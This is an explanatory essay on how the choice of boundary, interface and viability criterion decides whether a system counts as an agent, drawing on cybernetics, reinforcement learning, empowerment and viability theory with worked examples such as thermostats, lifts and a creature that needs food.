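# Observer-Relative Agency: How the Choice of Interface and Viability Criterion Decides What Counts as an Agent

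## The question and the basic terms

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists broadly agree that an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. They readily count people and most animals as agents, but disagree about simpler things.

A stone on a hillside stays put until something dislodges it, and then it rolls. A thermostat compares the temperature of the room with a setting and switches on the heating when the room is too cold. A bacterium swims towards food by changing how often its flagella, the rotating filaments that drive it, reverse direction. The bacterium seems a better candidate for agency than the stone, with the thermostat somewhere between them, but it is hard to say what would settle the matter, and measuring them more closely will not help unless we know what to measure. All three obey the same physical laws, and all three affect their surroundings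 and are affected by them.

Deciding whether a system is an agent requires a criterion. To apply one, an observer must choose where the system ends, which of its changes count as something it does, and what counts as things going well for it. A statement is observer-relative if it is true or false only once the observer has made such choices. The observer need not be conscious; a measuring program that sorts data into "system" and "surroundings" makes the same choices.

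### Four conditions for agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, work from four conditions:

1. Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
2. Source of action: the system originates what it does and is not merely pushed about.
3. Goal or norm: the system has some goal or standard that regulates its dealings with the environment.
4. Adaptivity: the system steers what happens to it in the light of that goal, so that its outputs respond to its inputs.

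A system that lacks any one of them is not an agent, although Abel and colleagues allow that agency could be a matter of degree. They take the list largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009), which has three conditions: individuality, "interactional asymmetry" (being the active source of the interaction) and normativity. The 2025 version splits normativity into having a goal and adapting to it. The split is useful because a broken thermostat that sends the same command whatever the temperature might still pass for a device with a goal, but it doesn't meet the requirement that its output respond to its input.

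The 2009 conditions are also stricter. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to mark itself off from its surroundings, not just have a boundary, as a cell does when it produces its own membrane. The norm must also come from the system, and the system must be able to fail to meet it. Planets have no norms because they cannot fail to follow the laws of motion. Barandiaran and colleagues apply these conditions to five cases.

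| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

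The middle condition is the hardest to state exactly. Energy will not do as a test, because a gliding bird lets the wind supply most of the energy and still steers. Statistical influence will not do either: except for a split second, someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are physically much alike. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the condition through modulation. They write *S* for the state of the agent, *E* for the state of the environment and *Q* for the conditions under which the two affect each other:

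d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical, since each state affects the other. The equation for *p* breaks this symmetry because, for some interval *T*, the agent's own state alters the terms of the interaction. The diver's muscles change contact with solid ground into free fall, and the cliff does nothing comparable to the diver. The authors concede that the modeller often decides whether a quantity is a parameter that the agent modulates or just another variable in the coupling. So even the strict version, which is meant to find agency in the system itself, can depend on the describer's choice.

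### The parts of a description

A *system* is the part of the world that an observer chooses to study, and its *environment* is everything outside it that can affect it or be affected by it. For someone repairing a refrigerator, the system is the cabinet and the motor, and the environment is the kitchen. They could count the food as part of either.

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next. In chess, this includes the position of the pieces and whose turn it is, but not how firmly a player put down the last pawn.

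The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. A cup of coffee in a room at 20°C might lose a tenth of its excess heat each minute, so its temperature *x* follows the rule *x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub> − 0.1(*x*<sub>t</sub> − 20). Coffee that starts at 80°C cools to 74°C after one minute and 68.6°C after two.

*Coarse-graining* means treating several distinct states as one. A car's fuel warning lamp does this by lighting up below, say, five litres and staying dark at every level above that. If a drive takes the tank from fifty litres to six, an observer who records only the lamp sees no change, while one who reads the gauge sees a steady decline, and neither has made a mistake. Similarly, someone who records a room only as "habitable" or "uninhabitable" may see no change all winter and miss every correction the thermostat makes.

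A *frame* is the full set of choices behind a verdict on agency. It consists of the boundary, the interface (the sensor values and actions through which system and environment affect each other), the viability criterion (what counts as continuing to exist or function), the timescale and the standard of adaptation. Judging whether a café is doing well requires similar choices, such as whether the business includes the flat upstairs and whether success means staying open or making a profit. A café that loses money every January may still prosper over the year, and its owner and its bank can disagree about how well it is doing even if they agree on the accounts.

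For Abel and colleagues, a frame consists of four commitments, one for each condition: a boundary, a reference object such as a set of causal variables, a principle for recognising meaningful pursuit of a goal, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work.

### Relative, arbitrary, unreal

Suppose that the verdict on the thermostat does change with the frame. Three different claims are then easy to confuse: that the verdict depends on a choice, that the choice is arbitrary, and that there is no fact of the matter about whether the thermostat is an agent. Evidence for one may not support the others.

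Velocity is real, even though its value depends on the choice of reference frame. A passenger walking forward through a train that is travelling at 100 km/h might move at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Observers who use the same frame and suitable instruments will measure the same speed, and a simple rule converts the speed in one frame to the speed in the other. Some facts hold in both frames. For example, the passenger is approaching the next seat at 5 km/h in either one.

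"Tall" is a looser case. A man of 1.80 metres is tall among jockeys and short among professional basketball players. His height is the same in both comparisons, but "tall" also requires a comparison class and a cut-off, and no instrument can measure the cut-off. The choice of class is still seldom arbitrary, since a racing stable, for example, has good reason to compare him with jockeys.

A choice is arbitrary when no reason favours it over the alternatives. The choice between driving on the left and driving on the right is close to arbitrary, since either would work. But once a country has adopted a rule, there is a fact about whether a particular driver was on the wrong side. To show that there is no fact about agency, one would have to argue that whether something is an agent remains unsettled even after the observer has fixed every choice, or that talk of agents is only a manner of speaking.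 Desmond and Huneman raise this kind of question in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, asking whether the agency of organisms such as bacteria and plants is real or a useful fiction. That question would remain even if every biologist used the same frame.

Abel and colleagues write that agency depends on "arbitrary commitments", which combines two claims, dependence and arbitrariness. Their examples support the first better than the second. The examples show that several boundaries or standards of adaptation are available, but not that none of them is better than the rest. Abel and colleagues leave this open, since they suggest that observers might select frames by how well they predict or explain. They draw this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating a system as though it had beliefs and desires. Barandiaran and colleagues agree that an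 observer can draw any number of arbitrary boundaries, but they hold that a theory of agency has to justify one boundary over the others, and they think the organisation of some systems provides the justification.

### Persisting and acting so as to persist

Continuing to exist is not enough to make something an agent. A granite boulder outlasts any bacterium, but it does nothing to bring this about. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, contrasted "mere inertial persistence" with an identity that is "continually executed by something done". One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the activity stopping. The boulder has no activity to stop, but a bacterium whose metabolism shuts down for good can no longer repair its membrane or sustain the reactions that make it up, so it disintegrates.

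Agents and other systems also differ in how their processes end. A stone that has rolled to the valley floor has reached an equilibrium, but we wouldn't say it has succeeded. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, holds that in agents, goals replace equilibria and norms replace laws.

To act so as to persist, a system must change how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep it going. In the 2009 definition, the change must help maintain some of the processes that constitute the system. The kitten doesn't meet this condition when it stays warm, because its mother keeps it warm. The tremor shows that activity by the system itself isn't enough either. The system need not intend to persist, but whether it lasts must depend in the right way on what it does.

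A thermostat is active and responds to circumstances, but its switching preserves the temperature of the room rather than the thermostat itself, which will hang on the wall unchanged for years if it is switched off. An observer could change both the boundary and the viability criterion by counting the thermostat, heater and room as a single system that exists only as long as the room stays near 20°C. The switching would then keep that system in existence.

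### Why thermostats have been hard to classify

The modern argument began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, and it became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement heads for no final condition. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that the definition was vague, and singled out a narrower class of behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal guides what the object does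 next. The paper does not mention thermostats, but they fit this class because they correct the difference between a reading and a setting.

Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignored the object's inner organisation, and critics objected to the omission. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that on their definition a motionless object with others moving around it exhibits "behavior". The stone would therefore count as behaving, but only at the lowest level of the classification, because in the 1943 paper only active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, can be purposeful.

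The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr raised a different objection, that feedback only carries out a goal and never sets it. As *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) recounts, Mayr thought that a genetic program sets an organism's goals much as a person sets a thermostat's target temperature. He also separated processes that a program guides from those that end where they do simply because of natural law, such as a stone's fall under gravity. This distinction separates organisms from falling stones but still groups them with programmed machines. Nahas considers that a failure, because a machine's purpose comes from whoever made or uses it, and so presupposes an agent with purposes of its own. Jonas had gone further, holding that cybernetics could not account for purpose in natural terms at all, and that the reality of purpose rests on phenomenology, the study of experience as lived. *Naturalized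 Teleology* (2023) examines his position.

Writers still disagree about whether simple feedback systems are agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence among the works that count them as agents, and Jonas and the philosopher Fred Dretske among those who do not. The textbook defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving and acting, which leaves much to the viewer's judgement. McGregor and colleagues do not take sides. They think it is worth knowing in what sense a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent, even if the sceptics are right that it lacks something important.

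Some of this is a disagreement about which concept of agency to use. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably take the best one. An ordinary thermostat does none of this. Adlam and colleagues do not claim that their concept is the only correct one. Such disputes end when each side says what it means. The dispute over the thermostat's goal is harder to settle, because two people can accept the same four conditions and still disagree about whether 20°C is a goal of the thermostat or of the person who turned the dial. They disagree because they have not agreed on where the thermostat stops or on whose standard of success applies.

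## The interface: choosing sensors, actuators and a boundary

One object can be treated as many different systems, so examining a thermostat more closely will not show where it ends. *Design for a Brain* (1952), by the psychiatrist and leading early cyberneticist Ross Ashby, defines a system as "any arbitrarily selected set of variables", which the experimenter lists. A variable is any quantity that a pointer on a dial could show. A grandfather clock has endlessly many, including the angle of its pendulum, the height of its driving weight, the reading of its minute hand and the temperature of its case. A clockmaker and a furniture restorer can therefore study the same clock as two systems with no variables in common.

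Ashby counted a list of variables as a natural system only if the same values are always followed by the same behaviour, however the system reached those values. A pendulum's angle fails this test by itself, since a pendulum at 10° may be swinging up or down, but its angle and momentum together pass. Ashby imagined an experimenter who sees only a clock and five dials, which show the angles of two separate pendulums, their momenta and the brightness of the lighting. Five dials allow 31 lists, and only three of them pass: the angle and momentum of the first pendulum, the angle and momentum of the second, and all four together. The experimenter can discover which lists pass without seeing the pendulums.

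The test limits the observer's choice but does not locate the edge of an organism. An animal's next action depends on its surroundings, so a list restricted to the animal will usually fail the test. Ashby's natural system is the animal and its environment together, and he considered the line between them partly a matter of convenience. For a cyclist keeping their balance, the list has to include the angle of the handlebars, the sideways movement of the wheels and the rider's tilt. An observer can assign the tilt to the rider or to the environment without changing the predictions for the whole system.

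### Actions and observations

An observer who has drawn a boundary must still say what crosses it. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an interface as a pair of finite sets, the actions *A* and the observations *O*, each with at least two members. The system and its environment take turns, one producing an action and the other an observation, and the record of these signals up to some moment is a *history*. An agent and an environment are then two functions:

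agent: each history that ends in an observation → a probability distribution over *A*

environment: each history that ends in an action → a probability distribution over *O*

The signal at a pedestrian crossing, for example, has the actions "red" and "green" and the observations "button pressed" and "button not pressed". One possible agent shows green if anyone has pressed the button since the last green, and red otherwise. It needs the history, not just the latest observation, because someone may have pressed and released the button several steps ago. Another possible agent ignores the button and shows green with probability 0.3 at every step.

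Both signals satisfy the definition, although the second responds to nothing and so fails the condition of adaptivity. "Agent" in this formal sense only names one side of an exchange. The definition excludes a system with a single action, but the number of actions depends on the observer's coarse-graining. If an observer records a signal only as "lit", the signal has one action and therefore no interface.

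Abel and colleagues remark that the two functions are symmetrical. If an observer swaps the sets *A* and *O*, every agent becomes an environment and every environment becomes an agent. At the crossing, the pedestrians' presses become the actions and the colours become the observations, so the pedestrians are now the agent and the signal is part of their environment, though nothing at the crossing has changed. The formalism thus lacks the "interactional asymmetry" that Barandiaran and colleagues required, in which one party alters the terms of the interaction and the other does not. Anyone who wants to count the pedestrians as agents but not the signal needs some other difference between them, such as how each side works inside or whose goals the exchange serves.

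### Moving the boundary

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues retell the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may belong with the person's means of acting and observing. It is natural to put the boundary at the tip of the stick when the person is using it to feel their way across a dark room, but at the hand when they are whittling it.

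Ashby had used similar cases and extended them to parts of the body. A mechanic's artificial arm can count as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery that the mechanic is struggling with. A sculptor's chisel can be described in the same two ways, and so can the bones of the sculptor's arm if the observer is interested in the nervous system. A child learning to chew has to manage both the bread and its own tongue, so both are environment for the cerebral cortex. Ashby granted that anatomy offers an obvious boundary, and thought the boundary became vague only when the observer sets anatomy aside and asks what each part does.

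Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, showed that moving the boundary in reinforcement learning changes quantities that many theorems rely on. Reinforcement learning is the study of how a program can learn from rewards. The program receives a *state*, takes an action, and collects a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *return* is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. The function *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) gives the expected return of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. An *optimal policy* always takes the action with the highest *Q*\*.

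Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it. An observer can treat the shrinking as part of the program, so that the states are full-sized screens, or as part of the environment, so that the states are the shrunken images. The program runs the same code either way, but *Q*\* is in general a different function.

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and then the game ends. The program cannot distinguish A from B and estimates that the action is worth 0.5. The environment has two states if the observer counts the merging of A and B as part of the agent, but one state with a random reward if the observer counts it as part of the environment.

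The choice also affects the *Bellman error*, which measures how far an estimate *f* is from being consistent with itself. The Bellman operator *T* replaces the estimate for each state and action with the expected reward now plus the best estimate for the next state *s*′, discounted by a factor *γ*:

(*Tf*)(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + *γ* max<sub>a′</sub> *f*(*s*′, *a*′)]

The error is the distance between *f* and *Tf*, and it is zero when *f* = *Q*\*. In a game that lasts one step, *Tf* is the average reward in each state.

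| | Blurring inside the agent | Blurring inside the environment |
|---|---|---|
| States | A and B | One |
| *Q*\* | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Program's estimate | 0.5 in both | 0.5 |
| Mean squared Bellman error | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reward that the standard theory guarantees | At least −0.5 | At least 0.5 |
| Expected reward in fact | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The program's estimate is seriously wrong under one boundary and perfect under the other. The guarantee of −0.5 is also useless, since no reward in this game is below zero. The last row is the same in both columns. Jiang points out that the expected return of any fixed policy, from the usual starting conditions, does not depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the results.

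The optimal policy can change too. Jiang's construction works like a game with a coin. The player's opening moves set the chance that the coin will land heads, between 50% and 100%. The player then calls heads or tails and wins 1 for a correct call. If the player cannot see how the coin landed, the best policy is to choose the opening that makes heads most likely and then call heads. A player who can see the coin wins every time, whatever the opening. If an observer counts the visible coin as part of the state, even though the learner's processing blurs it, the "optimal" policy will be the sighted player's. The learner cannot carry out that policy, and copying someone who did would teach it nothing about which opening to choose.

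An observer can take this to an extreme by counting every future random event as part of the starting state. The environment is then deterministic, and *Q*\* describes a player who knows in advance how every die will fall. Jiang calls this "boundary 0". It is mathematically sound, but using it means comparing every real agent with one that can see the future.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues credit Jiang's Proposition 10 with showing that the optimal policy and the Bellman error depend on the boundary. Jiang argues for both elsewhere in the paper, but Proposition 10 is about *realizability*, the assumption that *Q*\* is among the set *F* of functions that the learner can represent. It applies to a learner that receives a fixed batch of independent records, each giving a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In this setting, no algorithm is guaranteed to test realizability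 better than guessing would. Specifically, there exist a finite set *F* and a constant *ε* such that, for every *δ* > 0 and every sample size *n*, an adversary can choose the process that generates the data so that no algorithm has a probability of ½ + *δ* or more of correctly determining from *n* records whether *F* is realizable up to error *ε*.

The proof compares two worlds. In one, each visit to a state gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the constant estimate 0.5 is exactly right. In the other, each state has a fixed reward, which is 1 for about half the states, chosen at random, and 0 for the rest, so the same estimate is off by 0.5 in every state. If there are so many states that the learner almost never visits the same one twice, the rewards in both worlds look like a series of coin tosses.

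A learner that could return to a state and try again would soon tell the two worlds apart. But what counts as "the same state" depends on the boundary. A researcher can reset a computer game by restoring its whole memory, including the random-number generator, so the same random events follow. Or the researcher can replay the same sequence of screens and moves, after which the random events may differ. Jiang regards both resets as valid, each for a different boundary. The proposition therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Abel and colleagues draw from it, namely that records of ordinary behaviour may not be enough to check an assumption that holds under one boundary and fails under another.

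### Counting the differences that actions make

A boundary and a list of actions do not show whether the actions have any effect. Klyubin and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2005, called *empowerment*. It is the *channel capacity* from a system's actions to what happens later. Engineers use the same quantity for the most information a telephone line can carry. In the plasticity paper, Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes.

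For an action *X* and a later outcome *Y*, the definition is

empowerment = max<sub>p(x)</sub> *I*(*X*; *Y*), where *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the action, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The difference, *I*(*X*; *Y*), is the *mutual information*, measured in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum is over all probability distributions *p*(*x*) on the actions. If the system acts over several steps, *X* is the whole sequence of actions.

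Suppose a lift has four buttons, and each reliably takes it to a different floor. Once someone knows which button was pressed (*X*), no uncertainty about the floor (*Y*) remains, so *H*(*Y* | *X*) = 0. The uncertainty beforehand is greatest when all four buttons are equally likely to be pressed, so the empowerment of the lift's controls is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits.

Suppose the observer records only whether the lift is in the upper or lower half of the building. The four outcomes are reduced to two, and the capacity falls to log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. If the observer records only that the lift is somewhere in the building, one outcome remains and the capacity is log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits. The lift's measured power to make a difference has fallen from 2 bits to 0, even though the lift itself has not changed.

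The groups can differ in size. An observer who records only whether the lift is on the top floor puts one floor in the first group and three in the second. If all four buttons were equally likely, the mutual information would be about 0.81 bits. The capacity is still 1 bit, because it is calculated with the best distribution, in which the top button has a probability of one half.

Merging outcomes cannot raise the capacity. Anyone who knows the exact floor can work out which half of the building the lift is in, so they can infer at least as much about the button as someone who knows only the half. This holds for every way of choosing the buttons, including the best one. The result is called the *data-processing inequality*.

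Merging actions cannot raise the capacity either. Suppose the observer replaces the four buttons with two options, "go low" and "go high", and a coin toss picks one of the two buttons in each group. A person with the four buttons could do anything the two options allow by tossing the coin themselves. The options only restrict how the buttons can be used, so they cannot improve on the best use available before. In this case the capacity falls to 1 bit. It would have stayed the same if both buttons in each group had always led to the same floor, since choosing between them would have made no difference.

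Coarse-graining can hide some or all of a system's influence, but it cannot create influence that is absent from the finer description. A finding of 0 bits may therefore be due to the coarseness of the observer's record rather than a lack of influence. A positive finding is harder to dismiss, provided that the variables listed as actions really are the system's actions.

The number of steps an observer looks ahead can also affect how much empowerment they measure. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) calculated empowerment in small simulated worlds in which every transition probability is known. In one, a system moves left or right around a ring, and Tsiokos compared a version in which the effect of each move depends on the phase of a cycle with a version in which it does not. For a single move, the median empowerment was 1.05 bits in both versions. For two moves, it was 1.66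 bits with the cycle and 1.12 bits without it, because with the cycle, going right and then left could lead to different places from going left and then right.

The symmetry between agent and environment also applies to empowerment. Abel and colleagues define an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations influence its actions, and they prove that it equals the empowerment of the environment. At the crossing, the signal's sensitivity to the button is the same quantity as the pedestrians' power over the signal. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system might be an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. That would exclude the signal that doesn't respond to its button. Since each side's plasticity is the other side's empowerment, the two sides of an exchange seem bound to pass or fail this test together. The responsive signal would therefore be an agent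 in relation to the pedestrians if they are agents in relation to it.

### When an interface is a mistake

Tsiokos includes two control cases to catch false signs of agency. The first is a system whose state keeps changing but which has only one available action. Its empowerment is 0 bits whether the observer looks one, two or three steps ahead, because when only one action is possible, the outcome cannot carry information about which action occurred.

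In the second case, an outside schedule, such as a clock, determines what happens next, and the system's actions have no effect. Empowerment is 0 bits if the model treats the schedule as part of the surroundings, but 1 bit if it treats the schedule as the system's own action, because the schedule's two settings lead to different outcomes. An observer who uses the second model mistakes the schedule's effect for the system's. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out this error, because the observer has replaced the system's actions with a different variable rather than merging them.

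The two models of the schedule, which give the answers 0 and 1, make conflicting predictions about an experiment, unlike measurements of a train passenger's speed in two frames, which are compatible. If someone changes what the system does and leaves the clock alone, the first model predicts that the outcome will stay the same and the second predicts that it will change. The outcome stays the same, so the second model is wrong.

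Jiang's two boundaries pass this check. They assign different values to *Q*\* and to the Bellman error, but the program collects the same reward under both. The descriptions of the lift also pass, because an observer who records only which half of the building the lift is in makes no claim that conflicts with a record of its floor. Some interfaces are mistakes, but those that pass can still differ in what they reveal. For example, an observer who tries to predict a pendulum's motion from its angle alone uses an interface that is unhelpful but not wrong.

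A defender of relativity can correctly reply that the observer is free to move the boundary to include the clock. The schedule then comes from inside the system and does make 1 bit of difference to what happens outside. But that bit belongs to the clock and the original system together, and the original system still had no influence. Tsiokos takes a similar view of relativity in general, arguing that the results depend on which outcomes the observer records and how far ahead they look, but that this is "not an arbitrary observer effect", because those choices are part of specifying the claim. The control cases therefore show that an observer can misdescribe a system once its boundary is fixed, but not that the boundary was in the right place.

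Empowerment measures how much could depend on the variables at the interface, whatever sets them. It is calculated from what would follow if the action took each of its possible values, even when a clock with a fixed timetable sets the action. The enlarged system's score of 1 bit therefore does not show that it chooses its schedule. Empowerment also does not depend on whether the outcomes are good or bad for the system. A robot that can drive to either of two charging stations has 1 bit of empowerment, and so does a robot that can drive off either of two cliffs.

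## Viability: choosing what counts as persisting

We need a standard to say that a robot steering between two charging stations is better off than one steering between two cliffs. Continued existence seems the least controversial standard, since a system that no longer exists cannot achieve anything. But every system changes from moment to moment, so an observer has to choose which changes it can undergo and still count as existing.

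### Ashby's essential variables

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby treats the brain as a means to survival, so he needed a measurable definition of survival. An animal's matter and energy persist after it dies, so there is no obvious physical moment of death, although he noted that live and dead horses sell for very different prices. He proposed that an animal is alive as long as certain variables stay within physiological limits, and he called the ones most closely tied to survival the *essential variables*. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but he soon dies if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury. Essential variables also affect one another. When a rat's pulse stops, for example, its breathing stops too, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

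Ashby thought that experiments could identify these variables "quite objectively". The experimenter starts members of a species from many different initial states and watches what follows. The effects of a large change fade for some variables, but for others they grow until the animal has become something very different. The results rank the variables roughly by importance, which was all Ashby needed.

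The experimenter still has to judge what counts as "very different". The hormonal changes that start a caterpillar's metamorphosis lead to enormous changes in its body without killing it. The experimenter also needs the limits. Ashby held that naming the species fixes them, which works for rats, because physiologists broadly agree on when a rat is dead, but less well for a kind of system nobody has studied before.

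Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is more open about the choice. If a mouse escapes from a cat with its head turned or one ear missing, we would still say it had survived, but not if it ends up in four pieces or as amino acids in the cat's blood. Ashby lists all the states the mouse could be in as *M*<sub>1</sub> to *M*<sub>n</sub>. "We decide", he writes, for practical reasons, that "living mouse" will mean a mouse in one of the states *M*<sub>1</sub> to *M*<sub>k</sub>. The cat is an operation *C* that turns each state into another, and the mouse survives if *C* takes it from one living state to another. In one exercise, with ten states, five of them living, the reader has to say what *C*(*M*<sub>8</sub>) = *M*<sub>4</sub> would correspond to. It must mean that the cat brings a dead mouse back to life. The notation allows this, so we have to rely on biology to know that death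 is permanent.

Ashby used the same scheme for machines. A water bath with a thermostat is in a good state when its temperature is between, say, 36 and 37°C, and an automatic pilot is doing well when yaw, pitch and roll are all within limits. The bath's range is whatever its user wants, but it plays the same part in the mathematics as the mouse's living states. The scheme also covers a tortoise, whose shell passively blocks injury, and an unarmoured fencer, who has to watch the opponent and parry, because both keep their essential variables within limits. In a later lecture, Di Paolo (2006) used this idea to define adaptive behaviour as behaviour that helps keep the essential variables within viable limits.

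### Viable sets and forward-closed sets

The *viable set* contains the states in which a system counts as persisting or succeeding. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, call it the "good set" and allow it to be defined by conditions on the system, its environment or both. It might consist of all the states in which the room is between 19 and 25°C for a thermostat, or those in which body temperature is suitable for an animal.

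Virgo and colleagues treat the dynamics as physical and testable, but not the good set, which the observer supplies to express what should happen. A robot's designer can take the good set from the robot's specification. A biologist might use it to stand in for a hypothesis about how an organism evolved. Another observer might attribute a different good set to the same system.

A system that is in the viable set now may not stay there. Someone who has just stepped off a cliff is still alive. A *forward-closed set* is a set of states that the dynamics never leave. If *h* is the rule that gives the next state, a set *V* is forward-closed when *h*(*v*) is in *V* for every *v* in *V*. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if the viable set contains at least one forward-closed set that isn't empty, because the system can then start somewhere and remain viable for ever. (Their theorem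 concerns the beliefs that an observer can attribute to such an agent.)

Ashby had already pointed out that whether behaviour counts as stable can depend on the region we choose. Suppose a bath's thermostat is set to 37°C, something warms the bath to 40°C, and the temperature dips to 36°C before settling. This behaviour is stable in the region from 35 to 41°C, because the temperature stays within it, but unstable in the region from 36.5 to 41°C. Ashby added that the answer is unique once we specify the region and the starting state, so stability is observer-relative in the same way as velocity.

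### When the system has a choice

A forward-closed set describes a system whose next state follows from its present one. If the system has several actions available, we can ask whether any way of acting would keep it viable. The mathematicians Jean-Pierre Aubin and Arrigo Cellina took up a question of this form in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory* (1982), and contrasted it with optimal control, which looks for the best course of action by some criterion. Optimal control assumes a decision maker who controls the system, knows the future perfectly and settles on the whole course at the start. Aubin and Cellina thought evolving biological and social systems meet none of these assumptions and seem to have no aims, but face a "minimal requirement" to remain alive by satisfying "given binding constraints". Someone using the theory therefore doesn't have to specify a goal to maximise,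 but still has to specify the constraints.

Their central theorem applies to systems that change continuously. Let *K* be the viable set, *F*(*x*) the set of velocities available in state *x*, and *T*<sub>K</sub>(*x*) the directions in which a system can set off from *x* while staying in *K* or leaving it only negligibly at first. Under certain conditions of regularity, a viable course exists from every state in *K* if and only if

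*F*(*x*) ∩ *T*<sub>K</sub>(*x*) ≠ ∅ for every *x* in *K*.

At least one available velocity must therefore not point out of the set. For a boat on a lake with strong currents, this condition matters only at the shore, since any heading is safe for a moment in open water. At each point on the shore, at least one heading must not run the boat aground.

Often the condition holds for only part of the viable set. The *viability kernel* is the largest part in which some available action always keeps the system viable. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin write it as

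Viab(*K*) = {*x* ∈ *K* | ∃*u* ∈ *U*, ∀*t* ≥ 0, *φ*(*t*, *x*, *u*) ∈ *K*},

where *φ*(*t*, *x*, *u*) is the state that a system starting in *x* reaches at time *t* if it follows the course of action *u*. The order of the two symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for all") is important: a single course of action has to work at all later times.

If the number of states is finite and time passes in steps, we can compute the kernel as follows:

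1. Start with the whole viable set.
2. Discard every state from which no available action leads to a state still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 on what is left until a round discards nothing.

Tsiokos notes that the procedure takes no more rounds than there are states. It never discards a state from which the system could stay viable forever, because the next state on that viable course would have to be discarded earlier, and the one after that earlier still. Every state that remains at the end has an action leading to a state that also remains, so the system can stay viable indefinitely.

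### A creature that needs food

Consider a creature that is either at a place with food (F) or at a place with none (N) and has an energy of 1, 2 or 3. If it ends a step at the food, its energy becomes 3. If it ends a step at the other place, it loses 1, and it dies when its energy reaches 0. There are six living states: F1, F2, F3, N1, N2 and N3.

Suppose the creature can stay or move. If it stays when in F or moves when in N, it ends the step in F3. The first round of the procedure discards nothing, so all six states are in the kernel.

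If the creature can only stay, the first round discards N1, because staying there for another step is fatal. The second round discards N2, because it leads to N1. The third discards N3, even though the creature has full energy there and can survive two more steps. The three F states remain.

Now suppose that the observer counts the creature as viable only if its energy is at least 2, so the viable set is F2, F3, N2 and N3. A creature that can move can reach F3 from all four states, but one that can only stay remains viable only from F2 and F3. Suppose instead that "viable" means living away from the food. In N1, staying is fatal and moving takes the creature out of the viable set, so N1 is ruled out. N2 and then N3 are ruled out in turn, which leaves no state from which the creature can remain viable.

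| What counts as viable | States in the viable set | In the kernel if it can stay or move | In the kernel if it can only stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being alive | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Energy of at least 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Being alive and away from the food | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In *Viability and Capturability*, a chapter of *Viability Theory*, Aubin (2011) calls a set with an empty kernel a "repeller" because every course eventually leaves it. The kernel is empty here because the observer has set a standard that no creature with this metabolism could meet. It doesn't show that the creature is badly built, since the creature can survive from all six living states.

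The relations between the rows limit how far observers can disagree. If one viable set lies inside another, its kernel lies inside the other's kernel, because any course of action that keeps the creature in the smaller set also keeps it in the larger one. So an observer who shows that the creature can keep its energy at 2 or more has also shown that it can stay alive. Adding actions cannot shrink the kernel, as long as the creature is free not to use them.

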